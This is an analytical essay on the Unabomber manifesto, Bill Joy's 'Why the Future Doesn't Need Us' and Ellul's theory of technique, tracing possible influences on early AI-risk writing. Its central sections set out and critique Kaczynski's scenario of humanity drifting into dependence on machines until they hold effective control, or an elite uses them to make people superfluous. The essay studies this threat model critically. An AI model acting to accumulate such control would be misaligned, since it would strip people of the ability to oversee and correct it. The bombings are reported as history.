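# The Unabomber Manifesto, Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and the Early AI Risk Debate

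## The two texts and the idea of autonomous technology

*Industrial Society and Its Future*, better known as the Unabomber Manifesto, is an essay of about 35,000 words by Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski argued that industrial technology was taking away people's freedom and that only a revolution against the whole industrial system could restore it. The Washington Post printed the essay in September 1995, after he had threatened to kill again if no newspaper did. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could endanger the human species. Early in the essay he quoted several paragraphs by Kaczynski that he had found in a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

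Paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto deal with machines that take over human decisions. Kaczynski thought people might let this happen in small, sensible steps, until they depended on the machines too much to refuse their decisions. Writers on AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe or slip out of human control, now make similar arguments. Kaczynski owed a good deal to Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist who had written about technology and freedom forty years earlier. Did Ellul's critique of technology reach writing on AI risk through Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy? And did the link to a murderer discredit the critique, so that later writers avoided it or readers dismissed it?

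### The bombings, the printing and the arrest

Kaczynski grew up in Chicago, entered Harvard at 16, did his graduate work at the University of Michigan and taught mathematics at Berkeley before quitting abruptly. In 1971 he bought a plot of land outside Lincoln, Montana, and built a cabin there without heating, plumbing or electricity. Alabama Public Radio's *Ted Kaczynski, known as the 'Unabomber,' has died in prison* (2023), an Associated Press obituary, outlines the bombing campaign he ran from there. He admitted to 16 bombings. He killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer rental store, in December 1985; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, in December 1994; and Gilbert Murray, who headed a forestry association in California, in April 1995. He also maimed others, including the geneticist Charles Epstein and the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, both in June 1993. FBI agents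 built the name "Unabomber" from the words "university" and "airline", after the apparent targets of his first bombs.

Most accounts of the Unabomber's attacks, including the newspaper reports of 1995, list 23 people injured and date the first attack to 1978. Poynter (2015) lists 29 injured, and Barnett's *20 Years Later* (2015) dates the first attack to 1979.

In June 1995 Kaczynski, still anonymous and writing as a group named "FC", sent his essay to The New York Times and The Washington Post with an offer. The Spokesman-Review reported that week that he would stop trying to kill people if one of the papers printed the full text within three months and then printed three yearly follow-ups. He did not promise to stop destroying property. On September 13 the two publishers, Arthur Sulzberger of the Times and Donald Graham of the Post, met Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis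 Freeh, who urged them to print it for public safety. "You print it and he doesn't kill anyone else; that's a pretty good deal," Sulzberger said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber’s Manuscript*.

Later accounts disagree about what each newspaper then printed. Barnett writes that both papers ran 3,000-word excerpts on September 19, while according to ABA Journal's *April 3, 1996*, both published the manifesto that month. Reports from the time support neither version. The Roanoke Times' *Papers Print Unabomber 'Manifesto'* (1995), dated August 2, reported that both papers had run 3,000-word excerpts that day. Only the Post published the full text, as an eight-page supplement on September 19, according to Hernandez in *Entire Unabomber Manifesto Published by New York Times, Washington Post*. Both papers ran the publishers' joint statement and shared the cost. Barnett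 probably moved the August excerpts to the September date, an easy mistake, since even the headline of Hernandez's article says both papers published the whole manifesto.

The manifesto ran in the Post because the weekday Times was still printed at an old Manhattan plant that could not produce a separate section. The Sunday Times could have carried one, but The Independent's *I'm a serial bomber, published, you know* explains that neither publisher wanted to give the bomber the 600,000 extra copies that the Times sold on Sundays.

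Graham insisted that neither paper would have printed the essay for journalistic reasons, and he told Hernandez that he wanted it in a separate section because it was not part of the Post's news report. Some journalists thought the papers should have refused to print it. Reginald Stuart, then president of the Society of Professional Journalists, believed they had only fed the ego of a man with no respect for human life. The first 850,000 printed copies therefore reached readers as part of a truce and as a clue in a manhunt. No editor had presented the essay as an argument worth reading, which matters for any later claim about its reputation.

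The manifesto helped identify Kaczynski, though less directly than the usual story has it. The FBI had already sent the manuscript to dozens of professors, many of them historians of science, hoping one would recognize a former student, but by September it still had no good suspect. It was Kaczynski's family who recognized him. Linda Patrik, a philosophy professor married to his brother David, told her employer, Union College (1998), that she had begun to suspect her brother-in-law in the summer of 1995, weeks before the Post printed anything in full, because he fitted details that the FBI had released about the bomber. In mid-October a colleague downloaded the manifesto from the internet for her, and she felt sure at once, but David did not. The couple spent a month comparing the text with old family letters, and through a friend who was a private investigator, they had a retired FBI agent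 analyze the two sets of writing. Around New Year's Eve, he reported a 40 to 60 percent chance that one person had written both. They had agreed beforehand to go to the FBI if the chance was at least 25 percent.

Agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on April 3, 1996, and found journals and a coded diary there. He pleaded guilty to stop his own lawyers from arguing that he was insane, and in May 1998 a judge gave him four life sentences plus 30 years. He died in prison on June 10, 2023. In a journal entry from April 1971, he wrote that he acted "merely from a desire for revenge", which complicates the view that he killed for a theory. A psychiatrist who interviewed him in prison diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, which Kaczynski always denied having. Readers who wanted to dismiss the manifesto could therefore point to mental illness as well as the murders.

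### Ellul, Kurzweil and Joy

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. He had been active in the French Resistance, and he wrote as much theology as sociology. *La Technique* appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. It examines technique, Ellul's word for all methods that people choose for their efficiency, in every field of life. School timetables and lathes both count as technique. Ellul thought that technique threatened human freedom, but he did not want to abolish it by force. He hoped that people would learn to see it as one useful thing among others and so loosen its hold on them.

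Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who became known for machines that read printed text aloud. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence in the coming century, a prospect he mostly welcomed. The book also reprints the Kaczynski passage.

Bill Joy, born in 1954, did much of the early work on Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student. In 1982 he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and he was its chief scientist when *Wired* published his essay. He proposed that people give up developing certain dangerous technologies altogether, which he called relinquishment. His record in the computer industry made it hard to attribute the proposal to ignorance or dislike of computers.

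### What "autonomous technology" means

Ellul and Kaczynski share an idea that philosophers call autonomous technology, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. "Autonomous" here describes technology as a whole, not individual machines such as self-driving cars or robots without an operator. The idea is much older than computers.

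The Society Pages uses an ordinary car, with a driver, to explain the work of Langdon Winner, the American political theorist whose book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is the standard study of the subject. A car is of little use without roads, gasoline and traffic control, which in turn need refineries, road crews and licensing offices. Winner calls this a "chain of reciprocal dependency". In a hypothetical town, a few people buy cars to save time, and the town widens its roads for them. Shops move to the edge of town, where parking is easy, and the bus company, short of passengers, cuts its routes. After thirty years, a family without a car has trouble getting to work or buying food. Nobody voted to make cars compulsory, and each step was reasonable when people took it. Winner's point is that people commit themselves gradually, without noticing how hard it will be to turn back.

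Winner calls a further effect "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as adjusting human ends to suit the available technical means. People in the town once wanted to reach their friends and jobs, but the council came to judge every plan by how fast traffic moved.

The idea of autonomous technology is close to technological determinism, which in its strict form holds that technology follows a fixed path and society follows behind. *Autonomous Technology*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Winner's book, warns against equating the two. Someone who believes in autonomous technology can accept that the bicycle might have turned out differently and that governments can intervene, but denies that anyone fully controls technology's overall movement. The idea also differs from a conspiracy theory, because a conspiracy has somebody in charge. In June 1995 the Spokesman-Review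 described the manifesto as portraying a society in the grip of a shadowy international elite, a summary that leaves out what is distinctive about the idea.

Critics can object that carmakers lobbied for roads and planners drew them, so "technology" may be only a vague name for people who got what they wanted. The car example fits both accounts. The dispute is over whether those people could have acted differently and kept their positions, or whether others would have replaced them.

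### What would count as evidence

Each step in the possible line of influence from Ellul to Kaczynski to Joy to today's writers on AI risk has to be examined separately. Ellul may have influenced Kaczynski, and Kaczynski may have influenced Joy, without Joy influencing the people who write about AI risk today. A later writer can also repeat Kaczynski's conclusion about machines without knowing the reasoning behind it, including Ellul's idea of technique. Others could have read Ellul or Winner directly.

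Similar ideas are weak evidence that one text influenced another or that both drew on the same source. Aberystwyth University repeats Winner's list of earlier writers who held that technology is autonomous, including Thomas Carlyle, Charles Dickens, Henry Thoreau, Mark Twain, George Orwell and Kurt Vonnegut. They cannot all have taken the idea from one source, and none could have taken it from Kaczynski's manifesto. Someone who watched a town fill up with cars might reach it alone. The manhunt shows how such inferences go wrong. The FBI's task force believed that the bomber had encountered the history of science, or something like it, around Chicago in the late 1970s. He had worked in a factory near Chicago in those years, but his training was in mathematics. Even comparing the manifesto with Kaczynski's own letters gave only about even odds that he wrote it.

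Shared wording is better evidence of influence than shared ideas, especially when the wording is odd or when a copying error passes from one text to the next. An archive can show what a writer owned, read and took notes on, and when. A citation shows that a writer knew a text, or at least knew of it. An author's own account of where an idea came from is valuable but depends on memory and candor. Dates can rule out influence, since hardly anyone had seen the manifesto before the summer of 1995. Once the text was on the internet, anyone could have read it, so a later date is not evidence that a particular person did.

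Evidence that someone read Kaczynski doesn't show how much he influenced them. Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson on December 4, 2024, had posted a review of Kaczynski's ideas online in January 2024 and discussed him in private journals. Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, concedes that the extent of Kaczynski's direct influence will probably never be known.

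Stigma here means that people thought worse of the critique, or avoided it, because Kaczynski had made it. It is sometimes explicit, as when Sagar holds that something has gone badly wrong with any worldview only a few premises from the Unabomber's, which makes closeness to a murderer's views an objection in itself. Writers may also say that they left Kaczynski out on purpose, or apologize before citing him. Another kind of evidence is how critics of technology acted, and how others treated them, after violence that the public linked to their cause.

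Silence about the manifesto is weak evidence on its own, because a writer may never have read it, may have learned the same idea from Ellul and cited him instead, or may think it a poor piece of work. Kirkpatrick Sale, a well-known critic of industrial technology, called it "a woodenly written term paper". Some writers did discuss its ideas. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* quotes the social scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote that if the manifesto was the work of a madman, then Rousseau, Paine and Marx were scarcely more sane.

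Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that publishers would probably have rejected it if he had done nothing violent, and that he had killed in order to be read. The murders brought the essay most of its readers, but they also gave people their best reason to shun it. Measuring the stigma would require knowing how the same argument would have fared under another name, and no such case exists. Experimenters can come closer by showing one group of readers a statement with a hated name attached and another group the same statement without it, then comparing how far each group agrees. Psychologists call the difference a source effect.

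## What the manifesto says about handing decisions to machines

Writing as FC (1995), Kaczynski turns to intelligent machines in *Industrial Society and Its Future* after about 170 numbered paragraphs arguing against industrial society. He guesses that the next 40 to 100 years will decide whether the industrial system survives or breaks down, and he wants it to break down. In paragraph 171 he supposes instead that it survives and comes to run smoothly, and asks what life would be like. Paragraphs 172 to 174 give his answer for a world whose computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. He assumes the scientists' success without predicting it, to show that industrial society would end badly even if it worked as well as its admirers hoped.

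Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted only those three paragraphs, so his readers saw neither this condition nor the next few paragraphs, in which Kaczynski supposes that AI fails. In his *Forward to Technological Slavery*, a later collection of his writings, Kaczynski complained that earlier printings of the manifesto had errors and omissions, some of which changed the meaning of a whole paragraph. The Post's text of the passage and Joy's differ only in a few words, and none of the differences affects the argument. For example, people let machines make "more and more" of their decisions in the Post's text and "more" in Joy's.

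### The machines decide, or an elite does

Kaczynski reasons that if such machines existed, vast organized systems of them would do all the work, and no human effort would be necessary. People might then let the machines make all their own decisions without oversight, or they might keep control of the machines.

He begins with the unsupervised machines. He refuses to guess how they would behave and claims only that the human race would be at their mercy. An obvious objection is that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all power. Kaczynski replies that they would not have to, and that the machines would not have to seize it either. His reasoning, the drift argument, goes like this:

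1. Society and its problems grow more complex, while machines grow more intelligent.
2. The machines' decisions bring better results than people's decisions.
3. For that reason alone, people let machines make more and more decisions for them.
4. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
5. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
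6. People therefore have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decide, and the machines are in effective control.

Kaczynski argues that people could come to depend on machines to make decisions even if no machine is hostile and nobody makes a mistake. His argument rests largely on growing complexity, which he claims would eventually leave people unable to decide competently for themselves. If the machines were merely convenient, people could go back to making their own decisions and accept somewhat worse results.

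Kaczynski uses the same pattern several times before he discusses AI. He describes a man whose stronger neighbor demands some of his land, settles for half, and comes back for more until the man has none left. His account of the car, which starts as an option and becomes a necessity, resembles Winner's town. He expects control over people's minds to arrive in the same way, because a psychiatrist who prescribes an antidepressant, or a parent who pays for tutoring, is trying to help somebody. He thinks the public would resist such control if it came all at once, but not if it came through a long series of small advances. The car is a better model for the machines than the neighbor is, because the machines, unlike the neighbor, need not want anything.

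If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski expects most of them to control only small ones, such as a car or a personal computer. He thinks a tiny elite already runs the large systems and would continue to do so, but with better techniques for controlling everyone else. The elite would also no longer need other people's work, which would make the masses superfluous. What happened to them would depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might act as good shepherds, keeping everyone healthy and supplied with a wholesome hobby, and giving "treatment" to anyone who was still dissatisfied.

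Kaczynski does not think the elite would be free either. In paragraph 163 he compares its members to today's politicians and executives, who keep their positions only while their behavior stays within narrow limits. This blurs the line between his two cases, because an elite that relied on machines to run a system too complex for its members to understand would gradually come to depend on them like everyone else, and its control would be mostly nominal.

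### If AI fails

Kaczynski expects a bad outcome even without AI. In paragraph 175 he supposes that computer scientists fail to develop it and that people still have to work. Even then, machines take over more and more of the simpler tasks, which leaves a growing surplus of workers who cannot reach the level of training that employers demand. Those who keep their jobs need ever more training, have to be ever more reliable and docile, and do increasingly specialized work. In paragraph 176 he combines the scenarios, with machines doing the work of practical importance while people shine each other's shoes, drive each other around in taxis and wait on each other's tables. He finds this contemptible and expects many people to turn to drugs, crime or hate groups.

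Kaczynski admits in paragraph 177 that these scenarios do not exhaust the possibilities, but says he can imagine no plausible one that is more attractive. Whatever happens to AI, he thinks, technology is creating surroundings to which evolution has not adapted human beings, so either somebody will re-engineer people to fit or natural selection will adapt them slowly and painfully. He concludes in paragraph 179 that it would be better to dump the whole system. Paragraphs 172 to 174, which can look like a warning about AI when read alone, are part of a broader argument against industrial society in which every scenario ends badly.

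### An invented example

A hypothetical example makes the drift argument easier to check. An office decides 1,000 benefit claims a year, and its staff get 100 of them wrong. The manager buys a machine that gets only 50 wrong and lets it decide, so 50 fewer people receive a wrong decision each year. Without practice, the staff gradually lose their skill, until they would get 300 claims wrong if they had to take over again.

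If the manager switches the machine off in the first year, errors rise from 50 to 100. If a later manager does it after the skill has gone, errors rise from 50 to 300, an increase five times as large. Each year the manager asks whether the office would do better without the machine, and the answer is no by a wider margin than before. Each decision to keep the machine is therefore reasonable, even though switching it off later will cause more errors.

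This is still far from suicide. The office would survive 250 more wrong decisions, though they would harm the claimants. Kaczynski's argument requires the same thing to happen in farming, power supply, medicine and everything else at roughly the same time, so that no part of society could support the others while people relearned the work.

He also does not consider that the manager could keep the staff in practice by having them decide 100 of the 1,000 claims. At their old rate they would get ten of those wrong where the machine would get five wrong, so this would add five errors a year. If that much practice preserves their skill, switching off the machine will never add more than about 50 errors a year.

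Kaczynski could answer that each new manager can avoid those five errors by ending the practice, and that five real people would benefit. Managers would then drop the precaution for the same reason they brought in the machine. He could add that practice preserves skill only for claims people can understand. If the rules grow so complicated that even practiced staff would get 300 claims wrong, the precaution would not help. Kaczynski does not distinguish between people losing a skill through disuse, which practice can prevent if managers accept a few more errors, and the work becoming too complicated for people, which practice cannot prevent. His argument is much stronger in the second situation, but he gives no evidence of how common it will be.

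### Whether dependence means loss of control

David Watson, an anarchist critic of technology, responded to the manifesto within about a year of its printing. Writing as T. Fulano (1996) in *The Unabomber And The Future Of Industrial Society*, he quoted its sentence about being unable to turn the machines off and argued that people already depend on them, so the future Kaczynski feared had already arrived.

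Watson was attacking Kaczynski's politics, but his remark also raises a problem for the passage's argument. If depending on a system means losing control of it, people lost control long before anyone built an intelligent machine, and the passage describes nothing new. If people still control the systems they depend on today, Kaczynski has to explain why depending on intelligent machines would be different.

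The best reply is that people would also stop understanding the systems they depend on. Millions of people would be in danger without the electricity grid, but engineers understand it, and governments can order them to change it. In the late stage that Kaczynski describes, no human could make the necessary decisions competently, so nobody would know what to order. This difference is real, but small by Kaczynski's own standard. In paragraph 117 he complains that when a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it, and that officials, executives and specialists usually decide anyway. Someone who already has no say loses little when a machine replaces the official. Most of the manifesto is about whether individuals and small groups govern themselves, but the drift argument is about whether the human race does, so someone who cares little about small-group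 autonomy can still worry about the drift.

Control also comes in degrees. People can depend on machines in general and still refuse a particular decision or replace a particular machine. If a machine decides benefit claims, for example, a legislature can set the rules, a claimant can appeal to a person, and the office can buy a rival company's machine. Kaczynski's conclusion that people would have to accept all of the machines' decisions therefore does not follow from his claim that they could not turn the machines off.

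Kaczynski had general answers to proposals of this kind. In paragraph 133 he argues that laws and institutions eventually change or break down, while a technical advance stays available. He also thinks reformers tend to relax after a victory, while scientists continue their research. He doubts that competition between organizations would protect individuals. The future system may well consist of several organizations that both compete and cooperate, he writes, and he expects individuals to be powerless against all of them.

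In the office example, suppose every claim ends in a yes or a no, and the staff and the machine make mistakes independently. A reviewer in good practice would disagree with the machine on about 140 of the 1,000 claims and be right on 45 of those. A reviewer who had lost the skill would disagree on about 320 and be right on only 35. Most of the second reviewer's attempts to overrule the machine would be mistakes, so a sensible office would tell its reviewers to stop, and the right of appeal would remain in the rules but have very little effect.

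Kaczynski assumes that people delegate decisions to machines because the results are better, so people must be able to tell good results from bad. As long as they can, they have a reason to drop a bad machine and some way to compare it with its rivals. People can often judge a result they could not produce, as a patient can tell that the pain has gone without knowing any medicine. The drift argument therefore works best for decisions whose results are hard to judge, or appear so late that people already depend on the machine. Kaczynski should have discussed this limit, but did not.

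### Whether people could take control back

In paragraph 129 Kaczynski claims that technical progress within a society goes in only one direction. Once people and the system depend on an innovation, he argues, they can give it up only if something more advanced replaces it or the whole technological system is overthrown. The passage on intelligent machines relies on this claim but adds no evidence for it.

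Later in the essay he argues the opposite, because opponents might say that a revolution against technology must fail if technology never regresses. He says that technology which depends on large organizations does regress when they break down. After Rome fell, village craftsmen could still build a water wheel, but nobody rebuilt the aqueducts, and the Romans' methods of building roads disappeared. The two claims are compatible because he allows for reversal by general collapse. The drift argument depends on whether a society could take back decisions in one field and keep the rest of its technology. He supports the claim that it couldn't only with his principles of history, which he describes as rules of thumb with exceptions. In his final note, he also concedes that some of his statements may be flatly false.

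The office could go back to having people decide, but it would make more errors. Suppose the staff relearn their work over five years, getting 300 claims wrong in the first year, then 250, 200, 150 and 100. Compared with keeping the machine, the office makes 750 extra errors over the five years and 50 a year after that. A public that cared enough about having people decide could accept those errors. A whole society could go back only if food, power and medicine kept flowing while people relearned the work.

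Kaczynski thought that people would not turn the machines off, because doing so would amount to suicide. Yet in paragraph 167 he accepts that a sudden breakdown of the industrial system would kill many people, since the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. Fulano noticed that Kaczynski is therefore recommending the same suicide he says people would refuse to commit.

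Kaczynski argues that the breakdown will do more damage the bigger the system has grown, so the earlier it comes the better, and that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life. The office's numbers fit the first claim, because 50 extra errors are better than 250, but only if somebody is bound to switch the machine off eventually. If nobody has to, an early switch-off adds 50 errors a year and prevents nothing. The second claim conflicts with his own objection to a society in which remote strangers make life-and-death decisions for people who have no say, because the people who would die in his breakdown would have no say in it either.

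### The power process and the standard of freedom

In the world of the good shepherds nobody is massacred and perhaps nobody is unhappy, so Kaczynski has to explain why it is bad. He argues that people need what he calls the power process, which means having goals that take effort and reaching at least some of them. He thinks most people also need autonomy, meaning that they pursue their goals on their own initiative and under their own direction, alone or in a small group. In his view, a man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself at first, then become bored and demoralized, and eventually depressed.

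In the shepherds' world, machines would meet everyone's needs without effort. Hobbies would not fill the gap, because Kaczynski counts them as surrogate activities, his term for pursuing artificial goals merely to have something to work toward. The shepherds would therefore have to engineer people to no longer miss the power process. People might then be happy, but he says they would be reduced to the status of domestic animals. He defines freedom as the opportunity to go through the power process with real goals and without interference, especially from a large organization. By that definition, people under someone else's control are not free, however kind that person is.

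In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Ole Martin Moen (2019) objects that Kaczynski never defends the standards by which he condemns technology. Kaczynski lists its harms but leaves out its benefits, such as average life expectancy more than doubling since the late eighteenth century. He also judges the same misfortune differently depending on its source. He claims that disease did not much trouble "primitive man", who could accept it stoically as nobody's fault, whereas people in industrial society suffer from dangers that others impose on them. Moen asks why modern people could not be stoical too.

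One partial reply is that many people think it worse to be at the mercy of someone's decisions than to have bad luck, and a machine that decides benefit claims is more like an official than like the weather. But, as Moen points out, Kaczynski is comparing the quality of life in two kinds of society, and blame matters less to that comparison. People in pre-industrial societies also lived under the power of others, such as their tribes, and Kaczynski gives this little weight.

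One of Moen's examples is inaccurate. Moen says that Kaczynski dismisses the freedom to live in the wild because society grants it. The quoted words come from paragraph 76, where Kaczynski is discussing proposals that society should give people opportunities for the power process. Moen inserted the reference to the wild in brackets. Kaczynski's actual comment on moving to the wild, in paragraph 73, is the factual point that very little wild country remains.

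Other paragraphs give Moen's main charge better support. Much of Kaczynski's case for the power process looks like psychology, since he blames its disruption for depression, anxiety and much else, which psychologists could test. In paragraph 86, however, he writes that FC would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, because he considers it demeaning to meet the need for the power process through surrogate activities or by identifying with an organization. This is a moral judgment, so evidence about happiness cannot count against it, and he gives no argument for it to a reader who enjoys chess or is proud of a good employer.

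The good shepherds' rule looks terrible only by this standard. Almost anyone would object to the other two elites, one of which exterminates everyone else while the other manipulates them into dying out. The drift argument doesn't depend on the standard either. It describes how people could lose control, which anyone who wants people to govern themselves has reason to mind, whatever they think of a life spent on hobbies.

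Moen also criticizes Kaczynski for offering only two futures, eradication or something like Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, without arguing that these are the only ones. This is slightly unfair, because Kaczynski also considers scenarios in which AI fails. But he does rule out any good outcome, which conflicts with his other views. He holds that nobody can predict the consequences of a large change to society. He also says that nobody can guess how unsupervised machines would behave, so nobody can rule out that they would behave well.

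Moen accepts that some of the worries survive a fairer accounting of technology's harms and benefits. Nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a new technology well enough to control them, and a group that holds back will lose ground to groups that do not. In the Kaczynski passage, people delegate only because the results are better, but competition gives them another reason. An office that pays to keep its staff in practice may lose its budget to one that does not, so even a manager who sees the drift toward machines coming may be unable to stop it. Kaczynski developed this argument in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, published from prison in 2016. The argument also counts against his remedy because, as Moen observes, countries that kept their industry would gain the advantage unless every country shut its industry down together.

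## What Kaczynski took from Ellul and from other writers

The printed manifesto never names Jacques Ellul, but readers recognized his ideas in it. Some also saw similarities to the work of Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, or Paul Goodman, a social critic of the 1960s. For years nobody could tell which of these ideas Kaczynski had borrowed and which he had reached independently, because the evidence was among the papers that FBI agents had taken from his cabin. In 2000 the University of Michigan opened copies of many of those papers to the public in its Labadie Collection, an archive on radical movements.

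The political theorist Sean Fleming wrote two studies of Kaczynski. *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2021) traces the manifesto's sources. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), published in the *American Political Science Review*, Fleming concluded that Kaczynski was not an environmentalist.

### How Fleming tells a debt from a likeness

Fleming asks two questions about a set of political ideas: how its concepts fit together, and where its author got them. He needs both for the phrase "wild nature," which Kaczynski used in the manifesto and which was also used by Earth First!, an American group founded in 1980 that sabotaged logging operations. Fleming found that Earth First! activists pictured nature as a harmony among species, while Kaczynski pictured a violent struggle to survive. Kaczynski first heard of the group in about 1987, after almost a decade of bombings,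 which also counts against journalists' speculation that it had inspired him. He had complained about wilderness management in a February 1969 letter, and he cited the environmental historian Roderick Nash when he defined wildness in a 1979 essay.

Fleming calls the method forensic because he works from the same evidence the FBI used: the journals, notes, drafts and unpublished essays from the cabin. He also uses Kaczynski's prison letters and a second collection, which former FBI linguist James Fitzgerald donated to Pennsylvania Western University.

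Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*, an entry in a small online encyclopedia, lists the papers that Fleming cited in 2021. They include a handwritten draft of the manifesto, Kaczynski's notes on a book by Martin Seligman, and footnotes to the manifesto numbered in Roman numerals. Kaczynski marked these footnotes as private and noted that he had left them out of the manuscript he sent to The New York Times. He was in hiding and had good reason not to publish a list of his sources that could identify him, so the lack of acknowledgments in the published text is little evidence of how much he took from other writers. He had less reason to mislead anyone in notes he kept at home, although he may have expected somebody to read them one day.

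Fleming concluded from this material that the manifesto combines the ideas of three academics: Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Dates rule out some other candidates. Kaczynski read Mumford and Goodman only after he had sent the manifesto to the newspapers, and he had not heard of John Zerzan, an anarchist writer from Oregon who became one of his closest allies, until after his arrest. Fleming also found no evidence that Kaczynski had read Sigmund Freud or Rachel Carson, but this finding is weaker because people can read famous books without leaving any record of it.

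Fleming relies for some of these dates on what Kaczynski wrote in 2001, when he was quarreling with Zerzan and had a motive to play down any debt to anarchists. The earlier essays give the dates some independent support, since they show Kaczynski holding similar views in the 1970s.

The historian Peter Staudenmaier instead compared the manifesto with the work of German conservatives such as Oswald Spengler and Ludwig Klages, who attacked modern civilization in the early twentieth century. Staudenmaier admitted that he had no evidence of direct influence and thought that little information survived about Kaczynski's reading. Fleming answered that information covering more than 50 years of it survives and contains no trace of Spengler or Klages. Kaczynski knew of the philosopher Martin Heidegger but detested him.

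Fleming sometimes infers influence from resemblance too. He sees an echo of Edward Abbey's novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang* (1975) in a 1978 journal entry where Kaczynski boasts of littering in logged-over woods. But the only journal entry Fleming cites that mentions the novel is from January 1985. Kaczynski may have read the novel by 1978, or the resemblance may be a coincidence.

### The essay of 1971

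The best evidence that Kaczynski knew Ellul's work early is an unpublished essay, "Progress Versus Liberty", in which he refers to *The Technological Society*. The Labadie Collection holds a partial photocopy of Ellul's book with Kaczynski's annotations, but he seems to have made them after his arrest, so they are not evidence of what he had read before writing the manifesto.

Most accounts date the essay to 1971, but Fleming dates it to 1972. Encyc dates "Progress Versus Wilderness", the later essay in which Kaczynski cited Nash, to 1971, probably by confusing the two. On either date, Kaczynski had encountered Ellul's theory more than twenty years before the manifesto and several years before his first bombing in 1978.

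In the essay Kaczynski argued that continued scientific and technical progress would inevitably end individual liberty. He did not claim that the argument was original. His remedy was still peaceful, an organization that would campaign to stop federal funding of scientific research. His biographer Alston Chase noticed that the essay contains many of the manifesto's core ideas but doesn't mention nature, and inferred that Kaczynski added nature later to win supporters. Fleming's 1969 letter counters that charge, but Chase was right about the order in which the main argument developed, with the critique of technology coming before most of the psychology.

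Kaczynski recalled in 1998 that Ellul's book had delighted him because Ellul was saying what he already thought. If so, Ellul confirmed his views more than he changed them. But Kaczynski was proud of his mind and was looking back 27 years, so his recollection is not enough to determine how much he would have worked out alone. It does show that he recognized Ellul's ideas as the same as his own.

### Ellul's theory of technique

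In *The Technological Society*, Ellul defines technique as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency", meaning that nothing better is available at the time. People have always had methods. A potter who shapes a bowl as her mother did uses one without comparing it with every alternative. Technique begins when people deliberately look for the most efficient means, measure the results and apply the same habit to everything they do. Ellul finds it in the economy, in the organization of states and armies, and in methods applied to people, such as medicine, teaching and propaganda. Machines are the purest example, but by the twentieth century technique no longer depended on them.

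Ellul argues that once people have measured the alternatives, they still appear to choose, but they only register which method gives the best result. Four is greater than three, whatever anyone's personality. Similarly, a surgeon who learns of an operation that saves patients he used to lose does not really decide whether to adopt it.

Ellul also argues that technique grows by itself, because each new method makes others possible and creates problems that only further methods can solve. He thinks this growth is irreversible within one civilization. In his view, the parts of technique also depend on each other, so people cannot keep the good uses and drop the bad. His example is the police, whose methods for catching criminals work best if they can keep everybody under observation.

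For these reasons Ellul calls technique autonomous. Governments, markets and moral codes can slow it down or steer it for a while, but over time they adjust to it. Engineers do not direct it either, because one who insisted on the second-best method would be replaced by one who did not.

Ellul denied that this was inevitable. In a foreword to the 1964 American edition, he explained that he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities. He thought three things could change the course of events: a general war, an intervention by God, or a large number of people becoming aware of the danger and resolving to assert their freedom. He offered no program because he considered that a task for another book.

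The weakest step in Ellul's argument is the one about four and three. Suppose one drug cures 90 patients in 100 but makes most of them miserable, while another cures 80 and has no side effects. Nobody can calculate which is better until somebody decides how much misery a cure is worth. Ellul could reply that large institutions prefer what they can count, and that hospitals count cures more easily than misery. This is often true, but patients or legislators can make institutions count something else, so the choice is less automatic than he suggests.

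### The two accounts compared

Fleming reduces the manifesto to five claims, which UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes in full. Modern technology forms a single system that nobody controls. Human beings are badly adapted to life in it. Its growth will end in either the destruction or the total subordination of humanity. Only a revolution can prevent this. Left-wing activism is a pseudo-rebellion that distracts people from the problem. Fleming traces Kaczynski's view of technology, and part of what he says about maladaptation and the left, to Ellul. Kaczynski and Ellul differ most over revolution.

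| Point | Ellul | Kaczynski's manifesto | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nobody controls | All methods that people choose for their efficiency, in every field | The "industrial-technological system", which covers machines and also techniques such as advertising and management | Borrowed, with more weight on machines |
| Good and bad parts | Techniques depend on each other, so people cannot keep only the good ones | The same, with modern medicine as the example | Borrowed |
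| Turning back | Technical progress does not reverse within a civilization | It does not reverse unless the whole system breaks down | Borrowed, and turned into a reason for wanting a breakdown |
| How people are made to fit | Propaganda, psychology and schooling | The same, with drugs and genetic engineering more prominent | Borrowed and extended |
| What people need | No theory of needs that evolution has fixed | The power process | Absent from Ellul |
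| Freedom | An inner refusal to treat technique as sacred, which for Ellul rests on Christian faith | Going through the power process without interference from large organizations | Changed |
| Remedy | Awareness, with no program | A revolution that destroys the system | Changed |
| Intelligent machines | A passing remark on computers and politicians | Paragraphs 172 to 174 | No known source |

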